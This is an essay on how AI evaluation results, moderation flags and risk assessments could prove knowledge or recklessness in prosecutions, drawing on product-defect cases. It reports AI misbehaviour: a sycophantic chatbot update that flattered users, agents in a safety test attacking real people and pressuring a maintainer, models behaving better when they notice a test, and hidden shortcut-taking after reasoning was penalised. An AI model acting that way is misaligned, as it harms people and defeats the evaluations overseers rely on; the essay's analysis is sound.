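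## Evaluation results and failure rates as proof of knowledge

Most serious offences still require proof that somebody knew of a danger or consciously disregarded it, and an AI company's own test results are an obvious place to look for that proof. But a test usually shows how often a model causes harm, not whom it will harm. Suppose a health chatbot recommends a dangerous dose of medicine once in every 100,000 conversations, and its developer expects a million conversations. The managers have what lawyers call statistical knowledge, because they can be almost sure that the chatbot will endanger someone but cannot say who or when.

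### How small risks add up

If a model fails harmfully in a share p of its uses, and people use it n times, the expected number of harmful results is np. The chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Each use is harmless with probability 1 − p, so all n uses are harmless with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The formula subtracts that from one. It assumes the uses are independent, meaning a failure in one does not make a failure in another more likely.

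For the chatbot, p is 0.00001 and n is 1,000,000, so the expected number of dangerous recommendations is 10. The chance of none is about one in 22,000, so the chance of at least one is 99.995%, even though the risk in any single conversation is only 0.001%.

The near-certainty disappears if the managers are unsure of the failure rate. Suppose they think there is a 90% chance that the chatbot never makes this mistake and a 10% chance that it makes it once in 10,000 conversations. The average rate is still one in 100,000, and the expected number of dangerous recommendations is still 10. But the chance of any dangerous recommendation is only about 10%, because there will be none if the fault doesn't exist. A prosecutor who found "one in 100,000" in a company's files would therefore need to know how confident the managers were in that number.

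Small tests can also miss serious failure rates. If the chatbot made dangerous recommendations in three of every 1,000 conversations, or 3,000 in a million, a test of 1,000 conversations would still find none about 5% of the time. A test with no failures is therefore weak evidence against that rate. Ruling out a rate of one in 100,000 with the same confidence would take about 300,000 conversations without a failure. A manager who relied on the smaller test might be careless, but she would not know that the chatbot was dangerous.

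### Why near-certainty is usually not knowledge

Under the Model Penal Code, a person causes a result knowingly if he is aware that his conduct is practically certain to cause it. For murder, the result is the death of a human being, and the killer does not need to know who the victim will be. Someone who plants a bomb in a crowded station kills knowingly even if he has never seen any of the passengers.

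Read literally, the same words would cover the directors of a large railway, who can be practically certain that somebody will die in an accident on their lines over the next 20 years. Yet prosecutors do not charge them with murder for running trains. In "Statistical Knowledge Deconstructed" (2012), the American law professor Kenneth Simons argues that causing harm knowingly is normally much worse than causing it recklessly, but not when a person is certain of harm only because many small risks add up.

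Almost any activity is virtually certain to hurt someone if it is repeated enough times. If a delivery firm's vans kill someone once in 10 million trips, the firm can be more than 99% sure of at least one death in 50 million trips. A small firm with equally careful drivers can expect none. If statistical certainty counted as knowledge, the large firm would be killing knowingly only because it makes more trips.

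The definitions supply another reason. Recklessness requires an unjustifiable risk, so jurors can consider how useful the activity was and what precautions the defendant took, but the definition of knowledge has no such requirement. A hospital that performs thousands of operations knows that some patients will die from them. If that made the deaths knowing killings, the hospital would have to rely on narrow general defences such as necessity.

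The American Law Institute faced the same problem in civil law, where a person can be liable for intentional harm if he was substantially certain it would happen. The commentary to its *Restatement (Third) of Torts* would limit this to harm to a particular victim, or to someone in a small group in a localised area. This limit helps distinguish cases in which the overall probability of harm is nearly the same. If a model gives the wrong dose to half of its patients and a doctor uses it on a ward of 10, the chance of at least one wrong dose is 99.9%, slightly lower than the chance of harm in the million conversations. But each patient on the ward faces a risk of one in two, and the doctor could name all of them. A criminal court would be much more likely to find knowledge in the ward case.

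Statistical knowledge is better evidence of recklessness. The manager made one decision to release the chatbot to all its users, and she knew how many there would be. The 10 expected poisonings make the risk of that decision substantial, even though, as a defence lawyer would say, the one in 100,000 risk to each user is not. Whether releasing the chatbot is justifiable depends on what it achieves and how hard it would be to make it safer. Releasing it may be reasonable if it helps thousands of people take their medicine correctly and nobody knows how to reduce the errors. But if checking each answer against a standard dosage table would catch nine errors in ten, and she refused the check to save a week, the same failure rate could help convict her.

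### How closely a figure fits the charge

How useful a figure is depends on how well it matches the harm in the indictment, the setting where the harm occurred, the date of the decision and the person who made it. The table applies these tests to the health chatbot in a case where a patient has died from an overdose.

| | Strong evidence | Weak evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | The test counted dangerous doses. | The test counted answers that broke the company's style guide. |
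| Setting | Staff sampled real conversations with the released version. | Staff gave deliberately difficult questions to a version without safeguards. |
| Date | Staff had the result before release, or while they could still withdraw the chatbot. | Staff calculated the rate after the patient died. |
| Reader | The manager who approved the release had replied to the report. | The result was in an automatic log that nobody had opened. |

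A good match in one row does not make up for a complete failure in another. For example, an exact and relevant failure rate does not show what a manager knew if she never saw it.

When the Florida Attorney General's Office subpoenaed OpenAI's policies on violent users, it also asked for the date of every change to them. The dates of evaluation results matter too, because developers replace models often and a result for one version may not hold for the next.

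### The sycophantic update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is unusually frank about what staff knew before the release.

The model learned this sycophancy in training, although OpenAI's published guidelines for its models discouraged it. The company had made several changes to the training, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

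Before the launch, the automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they were mostly concerned with its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but the company's release process included no test for it. The company had to decide whether to hold back the update based only on the testers' impressions. It launched the update, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

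The people who decided to launch the update considered the testers' comments beforehand, but the comments are weak evidence that they knew the update could cause harm. A tester who finds the tone odd has not warned anyone that the model might encourage a distressed user to do something dangerous. The favourable metrics also gave the decision-makers a reason to think the update was safe. Launching despite the comments may have been careless, but this record would not easily prove that anyone was conscious of a substantial risk.

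The evidence became much stronger over the following weekend. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday its staff had seen that the model was misbehaving, and that night they changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday they began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so even a few days mattered. But if OpenAI had kept the update for another month because users liked it, a prosecutor could have argued that the company knew of the tendency and disregarded it.

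OpenAI also promised to block future launches over problems such as deception or an unhealthy personality, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the metrics looked good. Because of that promise, a manager who overruled similar doubts today would find it harder to say that she had no reason to take them seriously.

### Conversations about suicide

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that about 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It also estimated that about 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) gave a figure of more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026. At that size, 0.15% would be about 1.35 million people a week.

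That number proves OpenAI knew that many vulnerable people were using its product, but it does not measure how often the product fails them. A telephone crisis line also takes many calls from suicidal people, and the number of calls is not evidence that its volunteers give bad advice.

OpenAI's test results are closer to a failure rate. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, an automatic grader found that the new version of GPT-5 behaved as the company wanted 91% of the time, compared with 77% for the previous version. OpenAI chose these conversations because they were likely to produce bad answers, and it warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary use. Multiplying the remaining 9% by 1.35 million, which gives more than 120,000, is therefore not a sound way to estimate how many people a week receive a bad answer. Not every answer that falls short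 is dangerous, and the clinicians who rated the model's answers agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

OpenAI also estimated that the update had reduced unsatisfactory answers about suicide and self-harm in real use by 65%, but it did not publish the rates before and after. A fall from 10% to 3.5% and a fall from 0.1% to 0.035% are both reductions of 65%, but would be very different evidence. Staff must have compared the two versions somehow to make the estimate, so an investigator would want the underlying numbers, the dates staff calculated them and the names of those who received them.

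Dates matter even more for OpenAI's figures on psychosis and mania. On a test of difficult mental health conversations, the new version scored 92%, while its predecessor, which the public had been using since August, scored only 27%. OpenAI describes these automated tests as new, so staff may not have had the 27% figure when they released the older model. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025), the company said at GPT-5's launch that it was still working on better benchmarks for emotional distress. This shows that OpenAI knew its measurements were incomplete, but not that it knew what better ones would find. The older model's score would become important evidence of knowledge if staff had it well before 3 October, when the company released the improved version.

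Newer figures also omit the starting rates. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that safe responses improved by 50% in tests of long conversations about suicide and self-harm, and by 16% where the danger was to other people. In tests where the warning signs were spread over several conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant improved by 39% and 52% respectively. Nobody outside the company can tell from these percentages how often the model still fails. They are better evidence that by May 2026 OpenAI understood how danger could build up gradually and had a method that reduced it. Leaving that method out of another product would be hard to justify.

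Outsiders' tests can also put a company on notice. *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that Common Sense Media, a child-safety group, found in October 2026 that ChatGPT for Teens failed in five key areas. Three days later, *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covered a report that the company's alerts to parents had not worked. OpenAI can dispute such findings, but once the responsible staff have read them, it cannot say that nobody had raised the problem. The findings are not evidence of what anyone knew when earlier harm happened.

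### Flagged messages

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents are suing OpenAI. In their *First Amended Complaint*, they allege that the company's moderation software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, with 181 scoring above 50% confidence and 23 above 90%. They say the number of flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. No court has yet decided whether these allegations are true.

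If the records about Adam Raine are true, they match the harm, the setting and the date far better than any general failure rate, because they concern his own ordinary use before he died. Their weakness as proof of knowledge is that software produced the scores and perhaps no employee saw them. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that could not keep up with the disturbing messages it had to review. If that is right, OpenAI may have held thousands of urgent warnings that nobody had read. Managers who knew about the backlog and left the team too small could be reckless about users in general, even if they had never heard of Raine.

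A flag can also be wrong. OpenAI compares its detection system to a medical test for a rare disease. If one person in 10,000 has the disease and the test is right 99% of the time, testing a million people would correctly flag 99 of the 100 who are ill, but would also flag 9,999 who are healthy. Only about 1% of the flags would be right. A single flagged message is therefore weak evidence that a user is in danger. Hundreds of flags on one account are much stronger evidence, although they could still share an innocent cause, such as a user writing a novel about suicide.

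The software could also miss real danger. According to Courthouse News, the parents say it gave the last image their son sent a self-harm score of 0%. A civil jury might see this as evidence of a defective product. In a criminal case it could help the defence, because the score would have reassured anyone who looked at it. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* acknowledges that the company's classifiers sometimes underestimate how serious a message is, and that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations. But OpenAI published this in August 2025, more than four months after the death, so a prosecutor would need internal records to show that anyone knew it in April. The sycophantic update doesn't help the prosecution either, because it reached users two weeks after he died.

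OpenAI relies on the same conversations. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports the company's argument that the chatbot directed the teenager to seek help more than 100 times and that a full reading of the chats shows it did not cause his death. A jury could take the referrals as evidence that the safeguards were working, or equally as evidence that the danger was detectable more than 100 times and that repeating the same advice was not enough.

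The eight states that sued OpenAI in October 2026 make broader claims about what it knew. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states accuse the company of promising safety while its products were harmful. The states cite whistleblowers and other internal critics as a sign that OpenAI should be aware of the dangers. They also cite its admissions about the Hugging Face intrusion, and Iowa has added a separate claim about testing autonomous agents. Showing that a company should have been aware of a danger is enough for negligence, but to prove recklessness, a prosecutor would need to find out which managers heard the critics and what the critics told them.

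### When the measurement misleads

On 28 July 2026, the security team at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how agents in a routine cybersecurity test had taken sustained action against real people and organisations without permission. In one case Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI says that no harm resulted.

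AISI had given the agents access to the open internet and switched off some of their safety filters to find out what the models could do. A failure rate from such a test is poor evidence of what customers will experience. OpenAI found a very large difference between the two when it retested its agents after the Hugging Face intrusion. A company charged over harm to a customer would have good reason to object if the prosecution relied on a test without safeguards, but the objection would not help a company charged over harm that occurred during the test.

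AISI's follow-up analysis, published on 23 October, also gives reasons to distrust reassuring results. The researchers replayed the scenario and told Mythos 5 that its target was a real, unrelated person, but this did not reduce how often it attacked. When they asked the model separately about such an attack, it often answered that it would be harmful. A developer who tested the model only by asking it questions would have recorded a good score and learned little about what it would do. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also remarked more often that they were in a test. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in real use, and a manager who had read those remarks would have less reason to rely on the lower rate.

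Training can distort a measurement as well. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a shortcut-taking penalty to the model's written reasoning. The number of shortcuts the model discussed fell by 61%, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who counted only the discussed shortcuts would have thought the problem was shrinking.

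A manager who trusted such a count would have a good defence to a charge of recklessness, because she honestly believed that the model had improved. The defence is weaker now that Google has published its result, at least for people whose job is to follow this research. If a developer knew about the effect and applied the penalty anyway to make the numbers look better, it would have damaged its own ability to find out the truth, which could be evidence of willful blindness.

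A sound measurement sometimes comes too late to prove what anyone knew at the time of the harm. OpenAI, for example, calculated trends in cheating after the intrusion. Such figures may still help to prove that the model's tendency caused the harm.

### A risk assessment as evidence for both sides

Suppose a bank wants to release a chatbot for its customers. In tests, the chatbot reveals one customer's details to another in four of every 10,000 conversations. An engineer recommends installing a filter that reduces the rate to one in 10,000, running weekly checks, and withdrawing the chatbot if the rate rises above five in 10,000. The manager signs the assessment, installs the filter and releases the chatbot.

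If the bank is charged with recklessness, the file helps the prosecution prove that the manager was aware of the risk. It also helps the defence show that she took the risk seriously and reduced it, so the risk she accepted may have been justifiable. If the offence requires only knowledge of the tendency, the file still helps the prosecution but does little for the defence, because taking care does not show that she was unaware of the tendency.

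Suppose the weekly checks find a rate of nine in 10,000 for a month and the manager leaves the chatbot running. Her own limit becomes strong evidence against her, because it shows that she had already judged this level of risk too high. Without the assessment, the prosecution would have had to persuade jurors that nine in 10,000 was unacceptable.

Cohen and colleagues advise AI companies to document every decision about safeguards before they make it. If a test requires weaker safety controls, they recommend recording the risk assessment, the containment measures and who approved the decision. They think a documented analysis "can be an effective defense to a recklessness theory". This is good advice if the company follows its own analysis. A form copied from an earlier test, or filled in after the decision, would show little care.

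The advice also has a disadvantage for defendants. A record of this kind would identify who approved the restart of OpenAI's evaluations on 7 July and what that person had heard about the earlier escapes. It might show that the approver had examined the earlier incidents and reasonably trusted the repairs, or that she had been warned and had gone ahead.

### Using the evidence in court

American courts would admit much of this material. *Statistical Evidence* (2022) notes that the federal rules allow all relevant evidence unless something expressly excludes it. Judges can still keep out accurate evidence that is likely to mislead. They could reasonably exclude the calculation that turns OpenAI's 9% into 120,000 bad answers a week, because it draws a wrong conclusion from correct numbers.

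The rule against hearsay, which restricts the use of statements made outside court, still lets prosecutors use many internal documents. In a case against a company, they can generally use what an employee wrote about matters within his job. They can also use an engineer's warning against an executive to prove that she received it, though other evidence may be needed to prove that the warning was correct. In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), the Ninth Circuit held that coordinates generated by Google Earth were not hearsay because no person had made the statement. The party relying on a machine's output may still have to show that the machine is reliable, so a moderation system's error rate would matter in deciding whether jurors could see its scores.

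A separate federal rule prevents a party from using later safety improvements to prove culpable conduct, but permits their use for other purposes, such as showing that a disputed precaution was feasible. The rule exists so that defendants are not afraid to make repairs, and courts have developed it mainly in civil cases. Many courts do not extend it to investigations of what went wrong. OpenAI's new sycophancy tests might therefore be harder to use against the company than its published account of why it previously had no such tests.

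Companies sometimes route sensitive work through their lawyers to try to keep it secret. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court held that legal privilege can protect what employees tell a company's lawyers to help them give legal advice, but not the underlying facts. If an engineer emails an evaluation to a lawyer, the company may be able to withhold the email, but sending it does not make the original evaluation privileged.

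Documents that a company prepares for litigation have some separate protection from disclosure. After a hacker stole customers' data from Capital One in 2019, the bank's law firm arranged for a security company to investigate. A federal court ordered the bank to hand over the report in 2020, because the bank would have commissioned a similar one even if it hadn't expected a lawsuit. Developers test their models before release whether or not they expect anyone to sue, so routine evaluations would be even harder to protect. A company that wants to rely on its lawyers' risk assessment as a defence would also normally have to disclose the related advice, including any parts that hurt its case.

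A system card is a public document in which a developer describes a new model's tests and their results, so prosecutors can read it without a subpoena. Somebody at the company must have had those results by the date the card was published. The card does not prove that a particular executive read them, though an executive who approved the release would have trouble denying it. A reader must also check which version the developer tested, how difficult the questions were and whether the safeguards were on. An average can hide a serious weakness. For example, a model might answer 99% of medical questions safely but only 80% of those about children's doses. If the developer had both figures and published only the first, the unpublished breakdown would be better evidence of what its staff knew.

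System cards can also give organisations other than the developer knowledge of a model's flaws. A hospital that installs a model without a pharmacist to check its answers, after reading about its errors with children's doses, has notice of the tendency. Its managers may know more than the developer about the danger to their patients, because they know how many children are on the ward and what will happen after the model gives a wrong answer.

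## What product-defect prosecutions treated as knowledge

Prosecutors have used manufacturers' test results and complaint files to prove knowledge for decades. They have seldom had to show that anyone knew a product would hurt a particular customer. But they have usually charged companies with hiding a fault from a regulator or buyer, and rarely with selling the faulty product.

### Ford and the Pinto

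On 10 August 1978 a van hit a Ford Pinto from behind on a highway in northern Indiana. The Pinto's fuel tank was behind the rear axle, where a collision could crush it. The car caught fire and three teenage girls died. Indiana charged Ford with reckless homicide, and Ford became the first American carmaker to stand trial for homicide over a car's design.

Ford's crash tests had shown that the tanks of early Pintos could leak after rear impacts at moderate speeds. The jurors saw little of this evidence, because the girls' car was a 1973 model and the judge excluded most of Ford's documents about other years. The relevant Indiana law had been in force for only 41 days before the crash, so the prosecution had to focus on whether Ford had been reckless in that time by failing to warn owners or repair their cars. Ford had announced a recall in June. Its lawyers said it was contacting owners as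 fast as it could, and no small car would have survived a collision at that speed. The jury acquitted Ford in March 1980.

The best-known document from the Pinto controversy is a Ford memo of 1973 that compares the cost of preventing fuel leaks with the value of the lives saved. It put the benefit at

180 × $200,000 + 180 × $67,000 + 2,100 × $700 ≈ $49.5 million

for 180 deaths, 180 serious burns and 2,100 burnt vehicles. The cost was $11 for each of 12.5 million vehicles, or about $137 million. This looks like a confession of statistical knowledge. But the calculation concerned vehicles that rolled over, it covered cars and light trucks across the whole American market, and Ford had prepared it for the regulator. It was poor evidence of what Ford knew about a 1973 Pinto hit from behind.

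### General Motors and Takata

General Motors (GM) fitted some small cars with an ignition switch that turned too easily. A heavy key ring or a knock from the driver's knee could shut off the engine on the road, which also disabled the airbags. Engineers knew about the stalling by 2005 but treated it as an inconvenience. By the spring of 2012, some staff understood that the switch could stop airbags from working in a crash. Carmakers had five working days to tell the regulator about a safety defect, but GM did not report this one until February 2014.

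In September 2015 federal prosecutors charged GM with concealing the defect from the regulator and with wire fraud, which means using electronic communications to cheat people out of money or property. GM admitted the facts and paid $900 million under a deferred prosecution agreement, a settlement in which prosecutors file charges but drop them if the company keeps its promises. Prosecutors dropped the charges in 2018 and never charged an individual. GM's compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths, but the agreement did not treat any of them as a homicide. Preet Bharara, the chief federal prosecutor in Manhattan, explained at the time that selling a car with a deadly defect was not in itself a federal crime.

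Takata's airbag inflators could explode and throw metal fragments at people in the car. For about 15 years its employees gave carmakers false test data that made the inflators look more reliable than they were. In February 2017 the company pleaded guilty to wire fraud and agreed to pay $1 billion, including $850 million for the carmakers and $125 million for injured people. Most of the compensation went to the carmakers because Takata had admitted deceiving them. The company's criminal intent was to defraud its customers, and prosecutors did not have to prove that anyone at Takata expected a particular inflator to explode.

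### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The Boeing case concerned software called MCAS, which could automatically push the nose of a 737 MAX down. Boeing had told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which decided how much training pilots needed, that MCAS would operate only in unusual high-speed conditions. Boeing then extended it to lower speeds. In November 2016 Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the aircraft, noticed the change in a simulator and told a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". His earlier statements had been honest, and prosecutors alleged that the crime began when he and the colleague understood the change and did not tell the FAA.

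Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In January 2021 prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States, an offence that required intent to deceive the regulator. Boeing admitted responsibility under a deferred prosecution agreement. Mark Forkner, Boeing's former chief technical pilot, went to trial on fraud charges, and a jury acquitted him in 2022. Boeing's admission is therefore better evidence of what the company would accept in a settlement than of what a jury would have found.

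According to the Justice Department's *United States v. The Boeing Company*, the trial judge ruled in October 2022 that Boeing's conspiracy had directly and proximately harmed the families of the passengers who died, which made the families victims of the crime. This is one of the few rulings in these cases to link deaths to an earlier false statement made to a regulator.

Prosecutors said in May 2024 that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to run a proper programme to prevent fraud. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but the judge rejected the plea deal that December. After months of renegotiation, prosecutors agreed to drop the case if Boeing paid or invested another $1.1 billion, and the judge dismissed the charge in November 2025. He said that the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability" but that he had no power to refuse the dismissal (Insurance Journal, 2026). In *In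 re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026), three Fifth Circuit judges held on 31 March that the law on victims' rights did not allow them to review whether the dismissal was in the public interest. The families asked the full court in April to reconsider (Chiem, 2026, *737 Max Families Ask Full 5th Circ. To Weigh DOJ-Boeing Deal*).

### Peanut Corporation of America

Peanut Corporation of America sold peanut paste and other ingredients to food manufacturers. Officials traced a 2008–2009 salmonella outbreak to the company. More than 700 people fell ill and at least nine died.

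The Parnell case is the product case closest to a developer releasing a model after a bad evaluation, because the company had a bad test result for a particular batch of food and shipped that batch anyway. Many customers required a certificate with each batch showing a negative test for bacteria. Food Safety News' *11th Circuit won't hear or rehear anymore Parnell appeals* (2018) quotes the appeal court's finding that the company, at the direction of its president, Stewart Parnell, "even shipped the product after receiving confirmed positive test results". In a 2007 email, when results were late, Parnell told a manager to "just ship it" because he could not afford to lose another customer.

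Jurors also heard that the company sometimes retested a batch until it got a negative result, according to Legal Reader, a legal news site. This works better than it should, because salmonella is unevenly spread through food. Suppose 40% of the samples from a contaminated batch would test positive. After one positive result, the chance of getting at least one negative in three more tests is

1 − 0.4³ = 93.6%

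even though the batch is just as dangerous as before. A negative retest might be good evidence if the laboratory had made a mistake with the first sample. If not, it mostly shows that the company kept testing.

In September 2014 a jury convicted Stewart Parnell and his brother Michael, a food broker, of conspiracy, fraud and shipping misbranded food. It also convicted Stewart of shipping adulterated food. Jurors found Stewart and the quality manager, Mary Wilkerson, guilty of obstructing justice, according to the Justice Department's *Peanut Corporation Of America Former Officials And Broker Convicted On Criminal Charges*. Stewart received 28 years in prison, Michael 20 and Wilkerson five.

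The food offences were felonies because the defendants had intended to defraud or mislead. A certificate based on somebody else's test would be false even if the batch was clean, so prosecutors could prove fraud without proving that every shipment contained salmonella. They also did not have to prove that the Parnells knew anyone would die. Where the company had a confirmed positive, however, its knowledge was unusually specific, because the result concerned the food in that shipment.

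Wilkerson was convicted of lying to an investigator by saying that she had not known of positive salmonella results. The charge was based on a single question, but the appeal court thought the evidence against her "overwhelming", according to Bill Marler's *Peanut Corporation of America Prison Sentences Upheld*. An evaluation manager at an AI company could be guilty in the same way if she falsely told federal agents that she had never seen a report, whether or not releasing the model was a crime.

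The Eleventh Circuit upheld all three convictions in January 2018. In August 2025 it rejected a further challenge by the brothers, who said their lawyers should have tried to move the trial away from hostile local publicity. Food Safety News' *Six years of appeals ends with the Parnell brothers still in* (2025) reports that the judges took 320 days to decide.

### Gree's dehumidifiers

The Gree case differs because the crime was staying silent. Gree Electric Appliances made dehumidifiers in China, and Gree USA sold them in America. Charley Loh, Gree USA's chief executive, and Simon Chu, its chief administrative officer, owned part of the company.

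Under the Consumer Product Safety Act, a company must report "immediately" to the Consumer Product Safety Commission when it obtains information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a product has a defect which could create a substantial hazard. The company cannot wait until it is sure of the cause. Failing to report is a felony if the defendant acts knowingly and willfully.

By September 2012, Loh and Chu had received fire reports and test results showing that the dehumidifiers were dangerous, according to the Justice Department. They kept selling the dehumidifiers and did not report the hazard for at least six months. Later recall notices listed more than 450 reported fires.

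Gree's failure rate was low. The recalls covered about 2.5 million dehumidifiers, so 450 fires is roughly one for every 5,600 machines, and many of those fires may have happened after 2012. No one could have predicted which machine would catch fire next. Neither fact removed the duty to report, which depended on information about a hazard. The prosecution had to prove knowledge that the machines had a tendency to catch fire and a willful failure to report it.

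The authorities dealt with the companies first:

- In March 2016 Gree USA and its foreign affiliates agreed to a civil penalty of $15.45 million for reporting late.
- In October 2021 two foreign affiliates entered a deferred prosecution agreement with a penalty of $91 million, along with compensation for fire victims who had not yet received any.
- Gree USA pleaded guilty to willfully failing to report and received a $500,000 fine in April 2023, as the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Executives Sentenced Under CPSA for Not Reporting Product Hazards* (2025) recounts.

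A Los Angeles jury convicted Loh and Chu in November 2023 of failing to report and of conspiring to defraud the Commission. They were the first executives convicted of this reporting offence. The jury acquitted them of wire fraud. The verdict did not include reasons for the difference, but jurors could have believed the men hid the danger and still been unsure that they meant to cheat buyers.

In June 2025 the judge sentenced Loh to 40 months in prison and Chu to 38. Prosecutors had wanted up to ten years for each. Courthouse News reports that the judge thought the two men had put their own finances above consumers' safety, and that a defence lawyer complained that the Chinese parent had escaped with a deferred prosecution. The complaint has some force, since the parent made the dehumidifiers but the only people who went to prison worked for the seller. Cooley's *First-Ever Sentencing of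 Corporate Executives for Failure to Report* (2025) says both men appealed to the Ninth Circuit. No decision appears to have been published.

Prosecutors have since used the same offence against Royal Sovereign, which imported about 33,570 portable air conditioners between 2008 and 2014. The machines' drain motors could short-circuit, and investigators linked them to more than 40 fires and one death. The company pleaded guilty in August 2025 to one count of willfully failing to report (Falvey, Marquez and McMeel, *When Silence Speaks*, 2025). It had already gone out of business, so the conviction could do little to change its conduct.

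Other companies have faced only civil penalties for similar behaviour. In June 2026, Daikin agreed to pay $8.5 million to settle allegations that it had knowingly failed to report a fire hazard immediately (Feldman, 2026, *Statement of Acting Chairman Peter A. Feldman*).

### Uber's crash in Tempe

Uber's self-driving test car relied partly on machine learning to recognise its surroundings, so some of its behaviour was learned, unlike that of Ford's fuel tank or Gree's dehumidifiers. On the night of 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, the car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road away from any crossing.

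The National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the car's last seconds before the collision.

| Seconds before impact | How the system classified Herzberg | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Judged that she was not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Treated her as stationary |
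| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle, then switching between vehicle and unknown object | Treated her as stationary or as travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Treated her as stationary, then as travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Recognised an emergency, but held back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Sounded an alert and began to slow gently |

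The system probably learned its classification errors in training, but much of what made them dangerous came from rules and decisions that people had made. Each time the classification changed, the system discarded the record of where Herzberg had been, so it could not work out that she was crossing the road. Its designers had given it no way to expect pedestrians to cross except at marked crossings. They had added the one-second delay because they worried about false alarms. If the system could no longer avoid a crash, it would not brake at full force just to reduce the impact. Uber had also turned off the Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking to avoid possible radar interference. Volvo's simulations suggested that those systems might have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

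Uber had reason to expect people to cross the road there. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, its drivers had occasionally met pedestrians crossing mid-block, and it trained drivers for this. The board concluded that Uber had not adequately managed a foreseeable risk. It named the safety driver's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor.

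Some executives had also seen a failure rate. Five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in the self-driving unit, emailed its head, Eric Meyhofer, and six other executives and lawyers. He wrote that a car had been damaged nearly every other day in February and that "We shouldn't be hitting things every 15,000 miles", according to the BBC's *Uber told self-drive cars unsafe days before accident*. He blamed both the technology and the human drivers, several of whom he thought Uber had not properly vetted or trained. The warning reached the right people in time and was based on driving on real roads. It is weaker evidence about the risk of a fatal crash, because it counted all collisions that caused damage, most of which may have been minor.

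Uber faced no charge. The local prosecutors in Maricopa County had worked with Uber on a safety campaign, so they passed the decision to Yavapai County. Sheila Polk, the Yavapai County Attorney, wrote in March 2019 that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". Her office did not explain why, according to the law firm Jones Day (2019). In her letter, Polk recommended an expert analysis of the crash video to find out what the person in the driver's seat should have seen.

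Polk may have declined to charge Uber because a homicide charge would have required proof that the company was at least criminally negligent and that its conduct caused the death. The driver's inattention and Herzberg's decision to cross both made causation harder to prove. Another possible reason is that Arizona had very few rules on testing automated cars, so Uber had not clearly breached any specific duty. Because Polk decided eight months before the safety board adopted its report, her letter is weak evidence of how a prosecutor would view the board's findings. It also set no legal precedent.

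Maricopa County charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide, but she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' supervised probation (NHPR, *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*, 2023).

### Cruise's report

Cruise, a self-driving company owned by General Motors, faced a criminal charge after one of its cars injured someone. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which ran over her and stopped. The car failed to detect that she was underneath and dragged her more than 20 feet as it tried to pull over.

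Cruise had to report the crash to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator. The morning after the crash, Cruise employees described it to NHTSA in a video call without mentioning the dragging. They tried to play a video that showed it, but a technical problem cut off that part. That afternoon the company filed a written report that also left out the dragging, although the form asked what happened after the crash. Cruise sent NHTSA the full video the same day, but did not correct the omission then or in a second report ten days after the crash.

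In November 2024 prosecutors charged Cruise with providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence a federal investigation. Cruise admitted the charge, paid a $500,000 fine and entered a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, according to the Justice Department's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*.

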